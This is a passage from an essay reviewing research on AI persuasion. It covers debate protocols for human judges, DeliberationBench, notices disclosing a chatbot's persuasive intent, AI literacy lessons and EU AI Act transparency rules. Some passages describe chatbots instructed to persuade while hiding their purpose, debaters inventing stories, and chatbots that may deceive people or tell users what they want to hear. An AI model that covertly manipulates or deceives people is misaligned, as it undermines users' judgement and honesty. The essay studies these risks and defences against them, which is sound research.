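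That advantage disappears if the judge can't verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. The planning officer would then have two confident accounts of a report she hasn't read. Debate also can't help much if neither side knows the relevant fact, and it can't lead the judge to the right answer if both options are wrong.

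A debater with the right answer can argue badly even when good evidence is available. This was the most common cause of judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates, usually because that debater chose poor quotations. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was having read the story. A judge may find it much harder to follow a dispute about a long chain of technical reasoning, where checking one quotation settles very little.

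### Debates about unfamiliar science

Newer studies have made the judge's task more realistic by including people who start with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate to a single advocate, using judges who disagreed about COVID-19 beforehand and claims about it that experts had checked against scientific articles. It concludes that debate helps people assess controversial claims.

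*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that these aircraft had never existed. All participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

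| What participants read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a majority vote of the group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These results support the idea that opposition helps people correct their beliefs, but they are much weaker than the 88% result. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in the basic debate experiment and 80 in the single-advocate one. With so few people, we can't rule out that judges were only guessing after a debate, or that the final nine-point gap between the two methods was due to chance.

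The debate group's 16-point improvement is stronger evidence. But that group began below 50%, and unsure people guessing again would have raised its score toward 50%. No group answered twice without reading anything, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the debate.

The smaller benefit probably has several causes. Khan and colleagues' debaters had a text that contained the answer and software that verified their quotations. Carro and colleagues' debaters relied on what the model had learned in training, and their debates were shorter, at up to 600 words. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept only the best 21 of 30, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants were new to the task and judged one debate each. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments with short debates had also failed to improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the information.

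Voting produced the highest accuracy. The researchers used the answers people had already given to calculate how groups would have voted. The gain makes sense if the judges' mistakes are independent. The majority of three judges is right about 66% of the time when each judge is right 61% of the time, but about 43% of the time when each is right only 45% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy if most members start with the same misconception, unless the debate corrects enough of them first. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

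People's confidence was also a useful sign of whether they were right. In the story experiments, about two-thirds of judgements after a debate were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judgements made with that much confidence were right 74% of the time. An organisation could accept confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, but about a quarter of the judgements it accepted on unfamiliar science would still be wrong.

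### Help from the system under review

A cheaper approach is to have an AI system help people check its answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of assisted review. In one, participants could use the internet to check long answers from GPT-4, and half also received research guidance from GPT-4. The paper calls it "non-trivial" to give useful help to reviewers who know that a system is usually right but sometimes wrong.

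The guidance could have the same blind spots as the answer. If GPT-4 has misunderstood a question, it may suggest searches that support its misunderstanding, and a reviewer who already leans towards the answer may stop there. Two copies of one model can also share a blind spot in a debate, but one of them is at least instructed to look for errors.

However, debate takes more of the reviewer's time. Most people would need about four minutes to read a 900-word transcript, while the food-benefit caseworkers spent well under a minute on each question. An office with hundreds of routine questions a day couldn't hold a debate on every one. It could save debates for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences and the two sides have documents to quote.

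## Disclosure, training and the quality of deliberation

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot hear only from the chatbot, whereas a judge in an AI debate hears both sides. Their influence isn't always harmful, since someone who changes her mind after learning how a tax works is better informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes three ways it can go wrong: chatbots could push the public towards one political side, spread beliefs that have little to do with the truth, or deceive people and bypass their reasoning. To find out whether this is happening, researchers need some idea of how opinions would change if people considered an issue under good conditions.

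### Chatbots compared with citizens' discussions

Hewitt and colleagues' standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again.

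*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Its full list has 29 proposals about US politics, such as a wealth tax and ranked-choice voting, and 36 about how chatbots should behave, such as whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online. About three-quarters discussed one group of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the models' only instruction in them was not to reveal their name or company. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

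Hewitt and colleagues compared how deliberative polls and chatbot conversations changed average support for each proposal. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the chats, both for political proposals (p = 0.02) and for proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such link among people who had chatted about travel. A link of this kind can exist even if chatbots have smaller effects. For example, the polls might change support for three proposals by 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6 points, and the chatbots by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 points.

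These p-values mean that a link as strong as the observed one would rarely appear by chance. They don't measure how strong the link is, and chatbots could have moved people in the opposite direction from the polls on quite a few proposals.

Opinions also converged in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations. That rise wasn't clearly larger than the one among people who had discussed travel, so the chatbots may not have polarised anyone.

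Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. It may also matter that citizens in a deliberative poll meet people from the other side, whereas a chatbot can describe an opponent's view without the user having to face anyone who holds it.

### Whether deliberative polls are a fair standard

This standard is attractive mainly because people with opposing politics can agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on the right answer. But experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and a chatbot might do better than a poll by mentioning something they left out. Poll results also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration.

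A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares people's final opinions without measuring how they formed them. We trust deliberative polls because of their balanced materials and competing experts. A chatbot that invented statistics could score well if its users' opinions happened to shift in the same direction as those of the citizens in the polls, and an honest chatbot could score badly. The researchers accept that similar results don't imply similar causes, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

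The models may also have learned the arguments used in these polls, or even the results, from their training data. If so, the agreement might not extend to new issues.

The benchmark therefore seems most useful for flagging possible problems. If a chatbot moves people's opinions in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, someone should read the conversations to find out why. Agreement with the poll is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and we can learn little from this experiment about chatbots that are trying to persuade.

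### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them is one way to protect them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this disclosure of intent with the more common notice that the user is talking to an AI.

In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in the British study of 707 issues, and gave the chatbot that study's instruction to persuade with facts and evidence. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Only the notice differed between groups.

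| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| The conversation partner is an AI | 13.1 |
| The partner is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | 6.3 |

The AI notice made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of much more than two points in either direction. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI labels on written messages hardly affect persuasion. The likely reason is that people learned nothing new from the notice. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no notice falsely remembered one.

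The intent notice cut the change in opinion by about half. It named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its purpose. We can't tell which of these details mattered most. People may have reacted more to the planned secrecy than to the attempt to persuade them.

Participants who saw the intent notice argued back more, with 15.5% using phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. Those who saw the notice also thought less of the campaign and were more willing to see it punished, but they weren't clearly angrier.

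Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent notice reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. Each issue had only about 25 participants, divided among three groups, which is far too few to measure the effect on each issue separately. Their statistical model therefore pulled each issue's estimate towards the overall average, which also makes the issues look more alike. There is better evidence that the effect is general when the issues are divided into two halves. The notice reduced persuasion by 7.6 points on the more persuadable half and 6.2 points on the other.

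The effect could be smaller in everyday life if people get used to such notices. It could also be larger, because people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot as soon as they learn what it was set up to promote.

### Discernment and resistance

A good protection would make people reject bad arguments and still accept good ones. The intent notice clearly made people more resistant, but the experiment can't show whether it made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers had a language model check the chatbot's claims against the web, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. The notice therefore made people less receptive to arguments that were mostly factually correct.

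That may still have been reasonable, because accurate claims can mislead if someone has selected them. In an earlier example, a favourable audit raised a listener's belief in a policy from 30% to 63%. Suppose instead that there are three independent audits, each with an 80% chance of being favourable if the policy is good and a 20% chance if it is bad. A chatbot instructed to persuade her will show her a favourable audit if it can find one. It will find one 99% of the time if the policy is good, but also 49% of the time if it is bad. If she knows this, seeing a favourable audit should raise her belief only to 47%.

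In this example, learning the chatbot's purpose halves the effect of a true report on a perfectly careful listener. If the chatbot had ten audits to choose from, her belief should rise only to 32%. If she knew there was only one, she would have no reason to discount it. A discerning listener adjusts the discount to how much choice the chatbot had, rather than discounting everything by the same amount as a merely resistant listener would.

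Researchers could test whether an intent notice makes people more discerning or only more stubborn by adding one to the quiz experiment in which Claude argued for both right and wrong answers. A notice that makes people more discerning should reduce persuasion much more when Claude is wrong than when it is right. If the reduction is equal in both cases, the notice has only made people stubborn.

### Short lessons in AI literacy

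A warning can also teach people about chatbots in general, without revealing the purpose of a particular one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, may present only one side of an issue, and can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate.

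The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Some participants in the second experiment learned which position the chatbot would defend.

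The warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 48% across the two experiments, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. Naming the chatbot's position added no clear benefit, so people may not need to know a chatbot's actual purpose, as long as they know it could have one. The general message about AI bias in the study of party warnings was less pointed than these warnings and had no clear effect.

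The 48% figure is less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers calculated it by dividing the warning's effect on each topic by the opinion change among people who saw no warning. In the second experiment, each of those comparisons had only about 27 people per group, so many of the percentages are unreliable. On the 100-point scale, warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4. That looks more like a quarter than a half, although we can't simply divide one average by the other because they weight the two experiments differently. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a warning halves persuasion on any particular topic.

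The warnings didn't clearly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly specific to political persuasion. This is encouraging, but people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument. The researchers didn't compare good arguments with bad ones, or test whether the warnings would interfere with a chatbot correcting a false belief.

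*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing discernment, although with only 274 people. Half the participants spent about 15 minutes on an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and chose between responses based on which would score better. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then chatted with one of three chatbots, which asked for donations to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

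The tutorial cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If 50% of people would have agreed without the tutorial, about 37% would agree after it. The true effect could be much larger or close to zero. Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have built general resistance.

They also report some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial promised more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). But these averages come from small groups, and the participants knew that they wouldn't lose any money. The tutorial also raised people's self-rated AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so the knowledge that the questionnaire measured doesn't seem to be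 what protected those who had done the tutorial.

### What European law requires

Under Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The Act doesn't require chatbot makers to disclose the intent behind a chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must be informed of the system's "artificial, non-human nature". Under the guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, although riskier uses such as health or financial advice may need reminders. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

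The duty to identify chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026, a week after the British experiment began. The Digital Omnibus, a law that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates to 27 July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not this duty. A separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content applies from 2 December to systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* reports.

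The European Commission says the identity notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and decide how far to trust it. The British experiment suggests the notice won't do this when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. It could still help people who don't know, such as a voter who gets a phone call from an AI with a realistic voice.

A civil servant who drafts a briefing with an in-house chatbot may not see even this notice. The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, and the guidelines give the example of an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The guidelines also exclude decision-support software that shows people a result but doesn't let them interact with it. Identity notices have little effect, so their absence probably matters less than the lack of a duty to tell officials how the supplier has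 instructed the chatbot.

The rule for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making bookings or sending messages, comes closest to disclosure of intent. Under the guidelines, agents must also reveal whom they are acting for. A voter who learns that an agent works for a candidate can guess its purpose. However, naming the sponsor may not be enough. In the British experiment, the researchers presented the chat as campaign outreach, yet participants moved by about 13 points without an intent notice.

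Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising are a better model. Those rules require political advertisements to be labelled as such, to name their sponsors and to explain any targeting that uses personal data. They don't cover chatbots, but lawmakers could similarly require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions.

An intent rule would depend on companies and campaigns to describe their instructions honestly, which is why the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. It also wouldn't reveal a slant that nobody intended, such as the one in GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's would cover that case, but it would also apply to chatbots that deserve trust.

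An intent rule would have a drawback too. A health agency whose chatbot encouraged vaccination would have to tell people it was trying to persuade them, and the chatbot might lose half of its effect even if everything it wrote was true. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the notice helps people judge claims better or only makes them more resistant to all of them, and nobody has tested this properly.

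### Harms to the public as a whole

All of these experiments measure what happens to individuals. Chatbots could improve each person's judgement and still make the public worse at deciding together.

Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two policies, one of which is better for everyone. If each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better one and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If they all instead follow the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, each voter does much better, and an experiment that measured individual accuracy would show an improvement. But the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

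Real voters already share newspapers, parties and misconceptions, so they start well below 99.9% and have less to lose. Using several chatbots would also help if they made different mistakes. But Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences in how their six models changed people's opinions, and they cite earlier research that found very similar political biases across models. This eases the worry that one company's chatbot has an unusual influence, but it also means that competition between companies may do little to cancel out a slant their models share.

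The evidence for similarity is limited, though. Each combination of model and topic had only about 43 people, so the researchers could easily have missed moderate differences. They also compared changes in opinion, not the arguments people heard. Two models could use different arguments and have the same average effect, or give everyone the same arguments and leave opinions as divided as before.

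To find out whether chatbots narrow public debate, researchers could randomly assign whole discussion groups to use one model, several models or none before a public meeting. They could then count the different arguments people raised. A narrower range would matter even if nobody's opinion had changed, because a group can't weigh an objection that none of its members mentions.

These experiments would also miss the harm from unequal access to the most persuasive AI. To measure it, researchers would have to give AI to one side in some local campaigns and to both sides in others, then compare the results. I know of no study that has done this.

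Disclosure could create a similar inequality. If two campaigns used equally good models but only one disclosed its intentions, the British results suggest the secretive one would have an advantage of nearly seven points, which is more than AI's lead over champion debaters. The open campaign would also lose some public goodwill. Few campaigns will accept that disadvantage voluntarily, so a rule requiring disclosure of intent would need to bind everyone. It would also need inspectors who can read a chatbot's actual instructions, because voters who are used to seeing intent notices may assume that a chatbot without one is neutral.
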